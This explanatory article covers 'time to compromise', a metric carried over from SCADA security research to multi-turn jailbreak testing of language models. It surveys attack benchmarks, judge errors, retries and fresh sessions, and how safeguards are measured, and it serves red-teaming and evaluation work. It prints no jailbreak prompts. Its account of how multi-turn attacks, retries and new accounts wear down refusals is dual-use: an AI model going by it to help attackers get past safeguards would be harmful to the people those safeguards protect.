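# Time to compromise: measuring how long defended and undefended AI systems hold out against multi-turn attack

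## What time to compromise measures and where the idea comes from

Time to compromise measures how long a system resists an attacker before the attacker first succeeds. It comes from computer security, where the system is a server or a network and the time is measured in days. Researchers can apply the same measure to AI systems, chiefly to chatbots and software agents built on large language models. Developers train these systems to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but people keep finding ways to get them to comply. Sometimes one message is enough. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages, and the attacker usually adapts each one to the previous reply. A turn is one attacker message and the system's reply.

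Compromise is the first reply or action that meets a criterion of failure the tester has set in advance. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, checks each reply against that criterion. The time to compromise, written T, is the number of steps up to and including the compromise. If the first four replies are acceptable and the fifth is a failure, T is 5. The tester also sets a horizon, H, which is the largest number of steps allowed. If a system reaches a horizon of 10 without being compromised, the tester knows only that T is greater than 10.

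Time to compromise is mainly of interest for comparing systems. A developer who has built a new safeguard, such as a filter on incoming messages or an extra round of safety training, wants to know how much it helps, so the tester attacks the same system with and without it. These two versions are called the defended and undefended arms, "arm" being the clinical trial term for a group under comparison.

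### Two systems with the same failure rate

The usual summary of an attack test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed within a stated budget, here a number of turns. ASR is useful, but it doesn't show when the attacks succeeded.

Suppose a tester attacks two systems, A and B, 100 times each and stops every run at turn 10. Against each system, 80 runs succeed. Against A, 70 of the successes come at turn 1, five at turn 2 and five at turn 3. Against B, five come at turn 7, five at turn 8 and 70 at turn 9.

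| Turns allowed | ASR, system A | ASR, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

Someone who tests with single messages will conclude that A is hopeless and B is unbreakable, while someone who allows ten turns and reports only the ASR will conclude that they are equally vulnerable. Both measurements are correct. The median T (the turn by which half of all runs have broken) is 1 for A and 9 for B, but the bottom row of the table doesn't show this difference.

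Suppose A is the undefended arm and B the defended one. The safeguard then has no effect on ASR at ten turns, but it delays the attacker by eight turns at the median. That delay might matter a lot if a bored attacker gives up at turn 5, or if a monitor needs a few turns to notice the attack. It would hardly matter against a program that can send messages all night. Measuring T therefore doesn't settle whether the safeguard is useful, but it does show an effect that the ten-turn ASR misses.

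The ASR is still needed, though, because 20 runs in each system never broke, and an average of T over the 80 successful runs leaves them out. That average would be the same if 2,000 runs had never broken. The column of success rates at every budget, from turn 1 to turn 10, shows both how many runs broke and when, which is why the statistics of T use whole curves.

### Timing break-ins before AI

The early data came from undergraduates whom Jonsson and Olovsson invited to attack a distributed computer system, as they describe in *Security intrusion process* (1997). They continuously recorded what the attackers did, and from this and similar experiments they formed the hypothesis that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still working out how to attack the system, and a breach is unlikely and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, they use the methods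 they have learnt, and breaches are much more frequent. Eventually they move into an innovative phase, and the chance of success drops again.

In a companion article, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) report that the times between breaches in the standard phase follow an exponential distribution. The finding covers only that phase. It means that the chance of a breach in the next few hours doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the average gap between breaches is four hours, the chance of going another four hours without one is about 37%, whether the attackers have just succeeded or have been stuck for hours. Engineers use the same distribution to study the failure of machine parts, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that the ordinary methods of reliability engineering might work for security too.

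Jonsson and Olovsson's exponential distribution describes the time between breaches once attackers have got going. The time to the *first* breach also includes the learning phase, when the chance of success is different, so even on their account T as defined above shouldn't follow a plain exponential distribution. Assuming that it does has remained tempting since their work because it would be very convenient.

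The name "time to compromise" became attached to a specific formula in 2005. A team at Idaho National Laboratory wanted to estimate how much safer a round of security fixes had made a small supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which runs industrial equipment. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) defined time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a given component. They treated this time as a measure of effort, assuming that the attacker works at a steady rate, and built it from three subprocesses.

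In Process 1 the attacker already holds an exploit, meaning a working method of using a flaw, that fits one of the component's known flaws. McQueen and colleagues put the probability of this at

$$P_1 = 1 - e^{-vm/k}$$

where *v* is the number of known flaws on the component, *m* the number of exploits the attacker has ready and *k* the 9,447 flaws then listed in a public database. They set *m* at 50 for a novice, because one website offered 50 exploits that were trivial to use, and at 150, 250 and 450 for beginners, intermediates and experts, on a guess that the number grows exponentially with skill. Process 1 takes one working day on average. This figure comes partly from Jonsson's experiments, in which a pair of amateurs needed about four hours; McQueen and colleagues were unsure whether that meant four hours each or four in total, and they chose eight, "somewhat arbitrarily".

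Process 2 applies when there are known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker picks a flaw at random, tries to find or write an exploit for it, and moves on to another flaw if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days, the average time then between a flaw's announcement and the appearance of code to exploit it. The number of tries depends on the attacker's skill. A member of the team looked at 20 flaws and judged that a novice could use 15% of them, a beginner 30%, an intermediate attacker 55% and an expert all of them. An expert always succeeds on the first try, while a novice may try every flaw without success.

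Process 3 is the discovery of new flaws. New ones turn up on a component about every 30.42 days, and an attacker who can use only some of them has to wait for a suitable one. For an expert the expected time is 21 days; for a novice it is 193. In reality this process runs in the background the whole time, but McQueen and colleagues simplified by letting it count only when the other two don't apply or have failed. The expected time is then

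$$T = t_1P_1 + t_2(1-P_1)(1-u) + t_3u(1-P_1)$$

with $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ the average lengths of the three processes and *u* the chance that Process 2 fails. (This T is an average over imagined attacks. A tester's T, as defined earlier, belongs to one actual run.)

The formula is simplest for an expert, because *u* is then zero. Before the fixes, the most exposed component of the control system had 19 known flaws. That makes $P_1$ about 0.60, so the expected time is 0.60 × 1 day plus 0.40 × 5.8 days, or 2.9 days. After the fixes, 11 flaws remained, which lowers $P_1$ to 0.41 and raises the expected time to 3.8 days.

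### What the hardened system gained

By the most obvious count the fixes had been a triumph. A vulnerability scanner found 154 serious holes in the baseline system and 21 in the hardened one, a reduction of 86%. But an attacker goes for the weakest point, and the weakest point had improved only from 19 flaws to 11, or by 42%. The estimated times improved by less again, for three of the four grades of attacker:

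| Attacker | Baseline (days) | Hardened (days) | Increase | No known flaws (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 43% | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 15% | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 17% | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 31% | 21.0 |

The figures in days come from McQueen and colleagues, but the percentages are not theirs. They state that the time rose by "only 13% to 30%", which is the change divided by the hardened time. For the novice, they divide 23.6 days by 79.1 instead of by the baseline of 55.5. For the hypothetical system with no known flaws, they divide by the baseline, which gives a rise of as much as 624%. This isn't dishonest, but the same 23.6 days can be reported as a gain of 30% or 43%, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which time was used as the divisor.

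A follow-up study of the same control system explains the odd denominator. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) defines risk reduction as 1 − (old time / new time), which equals the change divided by the new time. The definition assumes that the probability of a successful attack is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so doubling the time halves the risk. McQueen and colleagues adopted this assumption because it was simple and the direction of the effect was plausible, but they admit that nobody knew how an increase in the time would really affect an attacker.

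The follow-up also times the whole attack, including the parts that the fixes did not touch. Reconnaissance takes a day. Getting from control of the component to control of the physical equipment takes an expert two days and a beginner 60. For a beginner, the safeguard therefore lengthens the full attack on the equipment from 74.2 days to 76.2. The same two days are a gain of 15% when only the component is timed, but under 3% when the whole attack is. Both figures are correct but cover different periods, so anyone comparing defended and undefended systems has to decide when timing should start and stop.

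The team calculated these numbers by scanning the control system, counting its flaws and putting the counts through the formula, without timing any attacks on it. McQueen and colleagues say the estimates "have not been validated". They also say their assumption that exploits are spread evenly over flaws is incorrect, because attackers are far more likely to have exploits for common software.

### Later criticism

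The metric caught on anyway. In *Comparing Electronic Battlefields*, Leversage and Byres (2007) proposed the mean time to compromise as a way for managers to compare rival security solutions. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) criticized McQueen's version but described it as one of the most successful security metrics in practice.

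Zieger and colleagues found several mathematical and methodological faults in the 2005 formula. One awkward spot is that a beginner who can use 30% of 19 flaws can use 5.7 of them, and this fraction then helps to set the upper limit of a sum over whole numbers of tries. Zieger and colleagues rebuilt every part of the metric with continuous quantities. The β in the name refers to the beta distribution, which they use to describe attacker skill as a smooth range instead of four grades. They also use the standard severity descriptions published with flaws, whereas McQueen and colleagues only counted flaws. They report that the new version gave more realistic predictions than the original when tested on the vulnerability database of a national computer emergency team.

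In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm (2014) analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computer systems over almost three years. A log-normal distribution for the time between intrusions, and a Pareto distribution for the time to the first one, fitted the data significantly better than the exponential distribution that Jonsson and Olovsson had seen among their students. The times would follow an exponential distribution if intrusions occurred at a constant rate.

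Under a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, many machines are compromised early, a few last an extremely long time, and the longer a machine has lasted, the less likely it is to be compromised the next day. This can happen even if no individual machine gets safer with age. If some machines are badly exposed and others hardly at all, the exposed ones are compromised first, which leaves a group that is less exposed on average. Whatever its cause, a long tail is a problem for a metric defined as an *expected* time, because a few survivors can dominate the average, and if the tail is heavy enough, the average is not finite.

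Holm's data make the constant rate look like a poor default, but they don't refute the student experiments, which concerned a single system and one phase of the attack. The data also include only detected intrusions. Holm found signs that each successful intrusion comes sooner than the last, which is a good reason to keep the first compromise separate from later ones.

### From days to turns

Testers who apply time to compromise to AI systems still measure the time to the attacker's first success and compare a system with a hardened version of itself. That time means little without a description of the attacker. McQueen and colleagues estimated that an expert would need 2.9 days to compromise an unhardened component, while a novice would need 55.5 days to compromise the same one, a far bigger difference than any of the fixes produced.

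Testers of AI systems usually measure time to compromise in turns rather than hours, because the hours an automated conversation takes depend mostly on the speed of the computers, though turns also have problems as a unit.

A more important difference is how easily an attack can be repeated. A serious attack on a control system could occupy skilled people for weeks, and once a team has broken in it knows how, so it can't attack the same system afresh. A conversation with a language model takes minutes. Unless the system has some memory across conversations, it starts each one in the same state, so a tester can run an attack a hundred times and record T each time. The tester can then estimate the chance of compromise at each turn from the results, without assuming that it stays constant or asking a colleague to grade 20 flaws.

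Looking requires recording the turn at which each run broke, and a large test can do without that. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network equipment company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn side comprised 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations, for all the models together. Some of the results, in per cent and percentage points:

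| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |

The negative numbers, where the multi-turn rate is below the single-turn rate, must reflect some difference between the two tests besides length. If a tester gives the same set of attacks more turns, the success rate can't go down, because an attack that has succeeded by turn 1 has also succeeded by turn 10. Here, the single-turn prompts and the multi-turn attacks use different methods and fall into different categories of content. The multi-turn rate is also a share of attacks, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations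 in which at least one attack succeeded could well be higher.

If differences between the tests can lower Nova Lite's figure by 35 points, they may also account for part of Gemini's 55-point rise. They are less likely to explain the change in ranking, because every model faced the same two tests. Gemini 3 Pro does better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, so a buyer who compared only those figures would choose it, even though it does much worse in conversation.

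Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from a finding that models are vulnerable without extra protection. Conley and Chang also relied on Cisco's own labels for which attacks had succeeded and did not re-examine them. An independent replication would be useful, though neither point shows that the rates are wrong.

Conley and Chang tested all 15 models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, so this is almost entirely a study of undefended systems. The closest it comes to comparing defended and undefended systems is its test of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the multi-turn ASR dropped from 88.30% to 43.47%. Conley and Chang publish no rates by turn, however, so their results don't show whether the model with reasoning held out longer or failed just as early in the attacks that still worked.

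## What counts as a compromise

To report success rates by turn, testers need a rule for deciding at which turn the system was compromised. Testers use different rules, which can give very different values of T for the same conversation.

Suppose an attacker wants help with a harmful task that has three phases. A judge scores each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (complete, usable help with the whole task), and the run lasts eight turns:

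| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The reply at turn 4 covers the first phase of the task, the reply at turn 7 covers the second, and no reply covers the third.

| Rule for a compromise | T |
|---|---|
| First reply scoring 7 or more | 4 |
| Running total above 15 | 5 |
| First reply scoring 9 or more | 7 |
| All three phases covered | more than 8 |
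| Final reply scoring 7 or more | no compromise |

A tester who chose the rule after seeing the scores could report almost anything, so the choice has to come first.

### Thresholds, totals and phases

The simplest rule stops the clock at the first reply that reaches a severity threshold. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) applied this rule in a small test of three frontier models. Three judge models score each reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable content), and a reply counts as a compromise when its median score is at least 4. The rule also requires at least two scores of 4 or 5, but with three judges a median of 4 already guarantees this. The judges see only the current reply, so earlier replies can't influence the score, but the judges also can't recognise a harmful answer spread over several replies.

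Four of the 15 conversations ended in a compromise, three at turn 1 and one at turn 2. The reply at turn 2 had a median score of exactly 4, so with a threshold of 5 that conversation would have lasted longer. How much longer is unknown, because Owiredu-Ashley ended each run at its first compromise.

A running total of scores is meant to catch an answer spread over several replies. In an early example, *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) scores each reply from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores over the conversation. The paper first defines a successful attack as one in which any reply scores 10 or the total passes a preset threshold. It later defines the reported success rate as the share of conversations in which some reply scores 10. Under that definition, the total helps the attacking program choose which conversations to continue but doesn't count towards the published rate. The two definitions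 could give very different success rates. For example, five replies scoring 6 each add up to 30, passing a threshold of 20 at turn 4, but the published rate would count the conversation as a failed attack.

A running total of per-turn scores never goes down, so a system that scores 1 at every turn, perhaps because its polite refusals mention the topic, will exceed a threshold of 15 at turn 16. A system that repeats one harmless-looking fragment five times also gets the same total as one that gives away five different fragments. A tester worried about fragments would do better to have the judge read the whole conversation so far and score what the attacker now has.

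Another way to handle pieces is to list the phases of the task and stop the clock when the attacker has them all. This makes sense if the harm depends on having everything, but it can make a weak safeguard look perfect. If the safeguard withholds only one phase out of three, T exceeds the horizon in every run, even if the attacker could find the missing phase in a library. Recording the turn at which each phase was completed takes little effort and lets readers judge the result for themselves.

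### A safety limit in place of a judge

If the system under test is an agent that operates equipment or software, the tester can ignore what the agent says and check what happened to the thing it operates. *NRT-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated nuclear power plant. Five copies of a language model play the control-room crew, in roles that include reactor operator and safety adviser, and an attacker sends them messages for up to ten turns. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep a plant safe, and marks each one as intact, degraded or lost. The run ends as soon as any function is lost, and the log records which message caused the loss. A degraded function doesn't count as a compromise. A language model also scores individual turns, but only to help researchers find near misses, and its scores don't affect the success rate.

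Judging a run by what happens to the plant avoids disputes over the crew's wording. A run counts as a compromise if the crew takes an action that makes the plant lose a safety function, even after a polite refusal. An alarming statement doesn't count if the plant stays within its limits.

The drawback of this rule is that it misses any harm that leaves the plant running. Some of the attacks try to extract the crew's hidden instructions. A crew could recite those instructions word for word while the plant ran normally, and the session would count as a failed attack. In the main test, these attacks led to the loss of a safety function in fewer than 11% of sessions for both models. *NRT-Bench* presents this as a sign that the instructions are well protected, but the result doesn't show how often crews revealed them.

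Because physical processes take time, a crew may make its decisive mistake at turn 4 but not lose the safety function until turn 6, so T partly measures how long the plant can tolerate a mistake. A plant can also fail without an attacker. Half of the main test's configurations start with a coolant leak, which an incompetent crew might mishandle regardless of the messages it received. *NRT-Bench* classes unsafe actions without an attacker as baseline behaviour, and anyone using this kind of rule needs runs without an attacker for comparison.

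Under this definition, four models were compromised at similar rates, but mostly in different sessions. Researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against each model, and each lost a safety function in 13 to 18 of them (8.7% to 12.1%). Fifty sessions compromised at least one model, and none compromised all four.

The effect of safeguards varied even more. With the plant starting in a steady state and the safety adviser able to comment but not veto, ten extra guardrail layers cut the number of broken sessions for GPT-5.4 mini from 13 out of 72 to one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number rose from 24 to 31 out of 72. No judge decided these outcomes, so a judge misreading the guarded replies can't explain the opposite results. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily have arisen by chance, and the attacker wrote fresh messages for each model in this part of the test. The improvement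 for GPT-5.4 mini is too large to dismiss as chance, though it comes from one configuration and one random seed.

### The first success or the final reply

In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) build and compare automated attackers. They argue for scoring only the final reply of each run, because counting any successful turn gives one attack many chances. Without a limit on turns, an attacker could keep asking until one attempt succeeded, and the success rate would mean very little. With a limit of ten turns, the fair comparison is with someone who sends ten separate single messages.

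If a single message works 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 40% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). A ten-turn attack that succeeds at some turn in 30% of runs is therefore less effective than ten unconnected messages, even though 30% looks far better than 5%. Scoring only the final reply gives each run one chance to succeed, however long the run is. Feng and colleagues add that a competent attacker should know when it has succeeded and stop, so the final reply is the one that matters.

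Many attackers don't. Among runs that succeeded at some turn, Feng and colleagues measured the share in which the same judge did not count the final reply as a success. It ranged from 3.7% to 37.5% across seven attacks, two sets of harmful requests and two judges. The range would be much wider if it included GOAT, an attack that always uses all ten turns. Their other tables give GOAT's success rates under both rules, and these imply that it loses about 73% of its successes by the final turn. The following figures are averages over five models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

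| Attack | Success at any of the first ten turns | Success at the final turn | Successes lost by the final turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 63.0% | 17.6% | 73% |
| FITD | 42.4% | 31.7% | 27% |
| SEMA | 83.8% | 67.4% | 20% |
| SEMA-Auto | 88.8% | 82.2% | 8% |

The last column averages the losses for the separate models, so its values don't exactly match what the other two columns would give. The gap is widest for GOAT against Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, which was compromised at some turn in 66.7% of runs and at the final turn in 5.0%.

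For a measure of time, the first success is still the right event to use. An attacker who gets a harmful reply at turn 3 still has it if the model refuses at turn 10. Feng and colleagues accept this and therefore report the any-turn rate separately. Final-turn scoring would also make T nearly meaningless. SEMA always sends seven messages, so every one of its successes would have a T of 7, whether the first harmful reply came at turn 2 or turn 7. A safeguard that delayed that reply from turn 2 to turn 6 would show no benefit.

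Final-turn scoring could overstate the benefit of a different safeguard. Suppose 80 of 100 runs in each arm break at turn 3, and the safeguard detects each harmful reply just after the system sends it and makes the system refuse from then on. Final-turn scoring gives an attack success rate of 80% without the safeguard (if the undefended system keeps complying) and 0% with it, even though the attacker gets a harmful reply at turn 3 in 80 runs of each arm. Recovery may be worth something if the attacker needed more than one reply, but then the tester should measure it as recovery.

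The complaint that multi-turn attacks get many chances is fair when a tester reports the any-turn rate at only one horizon. A time measure can answer it with the discovery curve, F(t), which gives the probability that a compromise has occurred by turn t. A reader can compare F(1) with other single-message attacks, and F(10) with ten separate tries. The curve also avoids the need to pick one budget, a choice that can change which attack ranks higher. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, SEMA succeeds within three turns in 82.2% of runs, behind SEMA-Auto at 85.1%. Within ten turns, SEMA is ahead, at 88.6% to 87.0%.

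### When the judge is wrong

A clock that stops at the first success will also stop at the judge's first false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Tested on a system that never does anything wrong, it will report a compromise within *t* turns with probability

$$1-(1-0.02)^t$$

Wrongly scoring 2% of safe replies as compromises would hardly matter in a single-message test. In a multi-turn test, if the errors are independent, the same error rate makes a perfectly safe system appear compromised in about 10% of five-turn runs, 18% of ten-turn runs and 33% of twenty-turn runs.

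Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that is oversensitive to a topic may flag every reply in a conversation about it. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of conversations, only 2% of runs would be falsely counted as broken, all of them at turn 1. If no conversation contained more than one error, the figure at ten turns would be 20%, so the 18% is close to the worst case.

The defended arm usually suffers more, because it stays under test for longer. Take an undefended system with a true hazard of 50% at every turn, the hazard being the probability of compromise at a turn given that the system has survived so far. Its true average T is 2 turns. The defended system has a hazard of 5% and an average T of 20 turns if nobody cuts the runs short. Now use the judge with 2% false alarms:

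| | Undefended | Defended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average T | 2.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Average T according to the judge | 2.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

The judge has the same error rate in both arms, yet its errors reduce the safeguard's measured benefit by a quarter. Even a flawless system would appear to last only 50 turns on average, which makes it hard to distinguish a very good safeguard from an excellent one with this judge.

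The 2% is an illustration, and real error rates depend on the judge and the replies. But there is good evidence that judges disagree widely. Feng and colleagues ran an attack called Crescendo against GPT-4o on AdvBench and gave the final replies to three judges. The most lenient judge counted 88.8% of the runs as successes, the next 44.2%, and the strictest 28.3%.

A judge can also score the same reply differently the second time. Crescendo stops when its own judge, built on GPT-4o, scores a reply at 80 or more out of 100. Feng and colleagues rescored the replies that had triggered a stop, using the same judge and instructions, and only 82.8% reached 80 again. In 71% of the disagreements, the second score was 0. For another attack, X-Teaming, the judge confirmed 92.0% of the hits. Neither figure gives a false-alarm rate, because the second score may be the wrong one. But false alarms should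 be especially common among first hits, since the judge may have scored several earlier replies and the run ends at the first one it accepts.

Judges also miss compromises, which makes the measured T too long. The size of the error depends on what the system does after its first harmful reply. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies. If the system keeps complying, the judge will probably catch the next one, and the average delay is only a quarter of a turn. If the system goes back to refusing, the judge has only one harmful reply to detect, so it records one compromised run in five as having survived.

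If the judge misses some harmful replies, a safeguard that shortens lapses without preventing them can look more effective than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 runs are compromised in each arm. The undefended system keeps complying, so the judge eventually catches nearly all 50. The defended system recovers after one bad reply, so the judge has only one chance to catch each compromise and catches 40. The safeguard then appears to have prevented about ten compromises, although it prevented none.

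### When the safeguard changes the judging

So far the judge's error rate has been the same in both arms, but a safeguard can change that rate because it changes what the judge reads.

Stock refusals are the easiest replies for a judge to grade, so a safeguard that produces them can seem to improve safety when it doesn't. Suppose two systems are both perfectly safe. The undefended one explains at length why it won't help and what it can offer instead, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of these replies. The defended one always returns the same one-sentence refusal, which the judge never flags. After ten turns, the judge will have recorded a compromise in about 18% of undefended runs and in no defended ones.

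When a filter blocks messages, the verdict can depend on which text the judge reads. If the filter blocks the attacker's message, the model writes no reply. If it blocks the model's reply, the model may have written something harmful that the attacker never received. The judge will then report a compromise if it reads the model's raw output, but not if it reads only what reached the attacker. Judging the raw output would therefore make a safeguard that only intercepts replies look useless.

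Some safeguards lead a system to cooperate in tone while giving away nothing useful. The strictest of the three judges that Feng and colleagues used has instructions to count a reply as a compromise if it clearly tries to comply, even if its code has errors. This rule is sensible for measuring willingness, but it gives no credit to a safeguard that reliably turns working attack code into broken code. If the undefended system refused some of those requests outright, the safeguard could even appear harmful.

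### Reducing the errors

The tester should first decide what the judge sees and apply the decision to both arms. Blind judging means mixing the replies from both arms in random order and removing labels, filter notices and anything else that gives away the arm. Stock refusals will still be recognisable, so a fixed rule can mark them as safe before judging starts, but the remaining replies in the defended arm are then not a representative sample of that arm.

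Human checks have to cover each arm separately, because a single error rate for the whole test would hide the problem with stock refusals. They also need large samples. If people read 150 harmless replies and find no false alarms, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 2%, and a 2% rate is enough to produce the 18% above. Getting the ten-turn figure down to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per turn, and demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 harmless replies with no false alarms.

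Checking the first hits takes much less work. Each run has at most one at a time, so a test with two arms of 100 runs starts with at most 200, and people can read them all. If a hit turns out to be false, the run has to continue from there, which is a good reason to let every run reach the horizon before judging it. People still need to read a sample of the unflagged replies in each arm to find misses.

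Where human readers are too expensive, the tester can have the judge assess each first hit again. If errors are independent, requiring a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate to flag the same reply twice reduces false alarms to 0.04% per turn, or 0.4% over ten turns. But a judge that misses 10% of harmful replies would then miss 19%. Taking the majority of three judgements on every reply, as Owiredu-Ashley does with three different models, would give about 0.12% false alarms and 2.8% misses. These calculations overstate the benefit of both methods, because judges tend to get the same replies wrong, and a single model asked three times will often repeat its mistake.

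Repeated judging does not test the choice of threshold. The tester can do that by calculating T at several thresholds and checking whether the comparison between the arms still holds. This requires the scores from every turn, including those after the first hit. The tester should vary the threshold for each score used in the rule, as there may be more than one. For example, *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for both safety and helpfulness.

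Even a full sweep only re-grades conversations in which the attacker was aiming for one particular success threshold. Feng and colleagues trained versions of their attacker with different thresholds, and raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 lengthened the average attack from 1.02 turns to 2.47. An attacker trained with a lower threshold will stop sooner, and re-grading its replies can't show what it would have done had it continued.

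## What counts as one step of an attack

Testers who agree on which reply was the first compromise can still disagree about how many steps the attack took. Suppose an attacker holds two ten-turn conversations with a defended system, fails in both, and succeeds on the fourth turn of a third. T is 4 if the tester counts only turns in the successful conversation, 24 if the tester counts turns in all three conversations, and 3 if the tester counts conversations.

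Suppose also that the same attacker broke the undefended system on turn 6 of the first conversation:

| Step counted | Undefended T | Defended T | Apparent effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in the successful conversation | 6 | 4 | Breaks a third sooner |
| Message, over all conversations | 6 | 24 | Lasts four times as long |
| Conversation | 1 | 3 | Lasts three times as long |

We can't judge a safeguard from one pair of runs, but even a hundred pairs like this one would make it look harmful in the top row. The clock in that row resets whenever the attacker abandons a conversation, so the 20 failed turns aren't counted.

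Counting money gives yet another answer. A chatbot normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every message and its reply together come to 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the attacker pays for 300 tokens at turn 1 and 3,000 at turn 10. A ten-turn conversation then costs 16,500 tokens and the whole attack 36,000. The successful conversation accounts for only 3,000 of these, or 8%, though it contains 17% of the messages. (Some providers charge less for repeated text, which would narrow the difference.)

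Testers use at least seven clocks, and each suits a different question:

| Step | Attacker's cost | Left out | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in one conversation | Length of the conversation | Abandoned conversations, withdrawn messages | How long a monitor has to notice this conversation |
| Any message, including withdrawn ones | Requests to the system | Length of messages, planning between them | What a limit on requests would do |
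| Repeat of one prompt | Bad luck with the replies | Work of writing the prompt | How reliably the system refuses a known attack |
| Whole strategy | Ideas tried | Messages spent on each idea | How varied an attacker has to be |
| Fresh session | Restarts, perhaps new accounts | Length of each session | What a limit on sessions would do |
| Token or dollar | The bill | Labour, unless the tester prices it | Whether the attack is affordable at current prices |
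| Hour of expert work | Skilled labour | Computing, special access | How long a similar expert might need |

### Building context and trying again

A step can add to a conversation, which changes the history the system responds to, so the chance of compromise may rise or fall. A step can also be a retry, in which the attacker discards the attempt and starts again from the same state. Each retry has the same chance of success, so the hazard stays constant however many tries have failed.

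Ten independent tries at 5% each give the 40% success rate from the earlier example only if every request in the test set is equally hard. If half the requests get through 10% of the time and the other half never do, the success rate on the first try is still 5%, but only 33% of requests get through within ten tries.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret when an attacker can retry. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model past its safeguards. Suppose an attacker sends every request ten times, and anything but a refusal counts as a success, which is a harsh rule. The share of requests that succeed at least once would rise from 8.5% to 59% if all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, but would stay at 8.5% if the same requests got through every time. A developer could show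 how much retrying helps by publishing success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

The reverse problem arises when a tester reports only the combined result of several tries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times. If one harmful response in five tries was enough to count, a model that refused 63% of individual tries could have had a harmful response rate of 90%.

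A failed conversation can lower an attacker's odds in the next one. OpenAI says it has made Astra's safeguards better at handling context across conversations, and that it treats accounts it considers high-risk more conservatively. In Astra's system card, it also says it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from flagged users. If two failed conversations get an account flagged, the third is less likely to succeed, and the attacker may need a new account to restore the original odds. A tester who works from a trusted account with these measures switched off gets independent retries that a real attacker might not.

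Turns within a conversation can be a mix of context and search. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took recorded attacks, removed the earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. Their "effective horizon" (unrelated to the tester's horizon, H) is the shortest remaining sequence that recovers about the same attack score. In successful attacks of three or more turns, it averaged 50% to 60% of the messages. For 111 successful five-turn attacks in a larger test, the average was 51%. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the second message alone.

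Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to discover what to ask later. A T of 5 may therefore combine two or three turns of search with two or three turns of necessary context, and someone who copies the finished attack needs only the context. This estimate of the necessary context may be somewhat low, though, because testing several shorter sequences and keeping the shortest that works makes it more likely that one succeeds by chance.

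### Giving every attack the same budget

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on turns and interactions. An interaction is one exchange with the system, whether or not it moves the conversation forward. If the system refuses and the attacker rewords the same turn, the retry counts as another interaction but not another turn.

They ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against four models. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 interactions. Then all five had the same limits: ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also compared the success rate according to each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. The results for GPT-5, in per cent:

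| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Common budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
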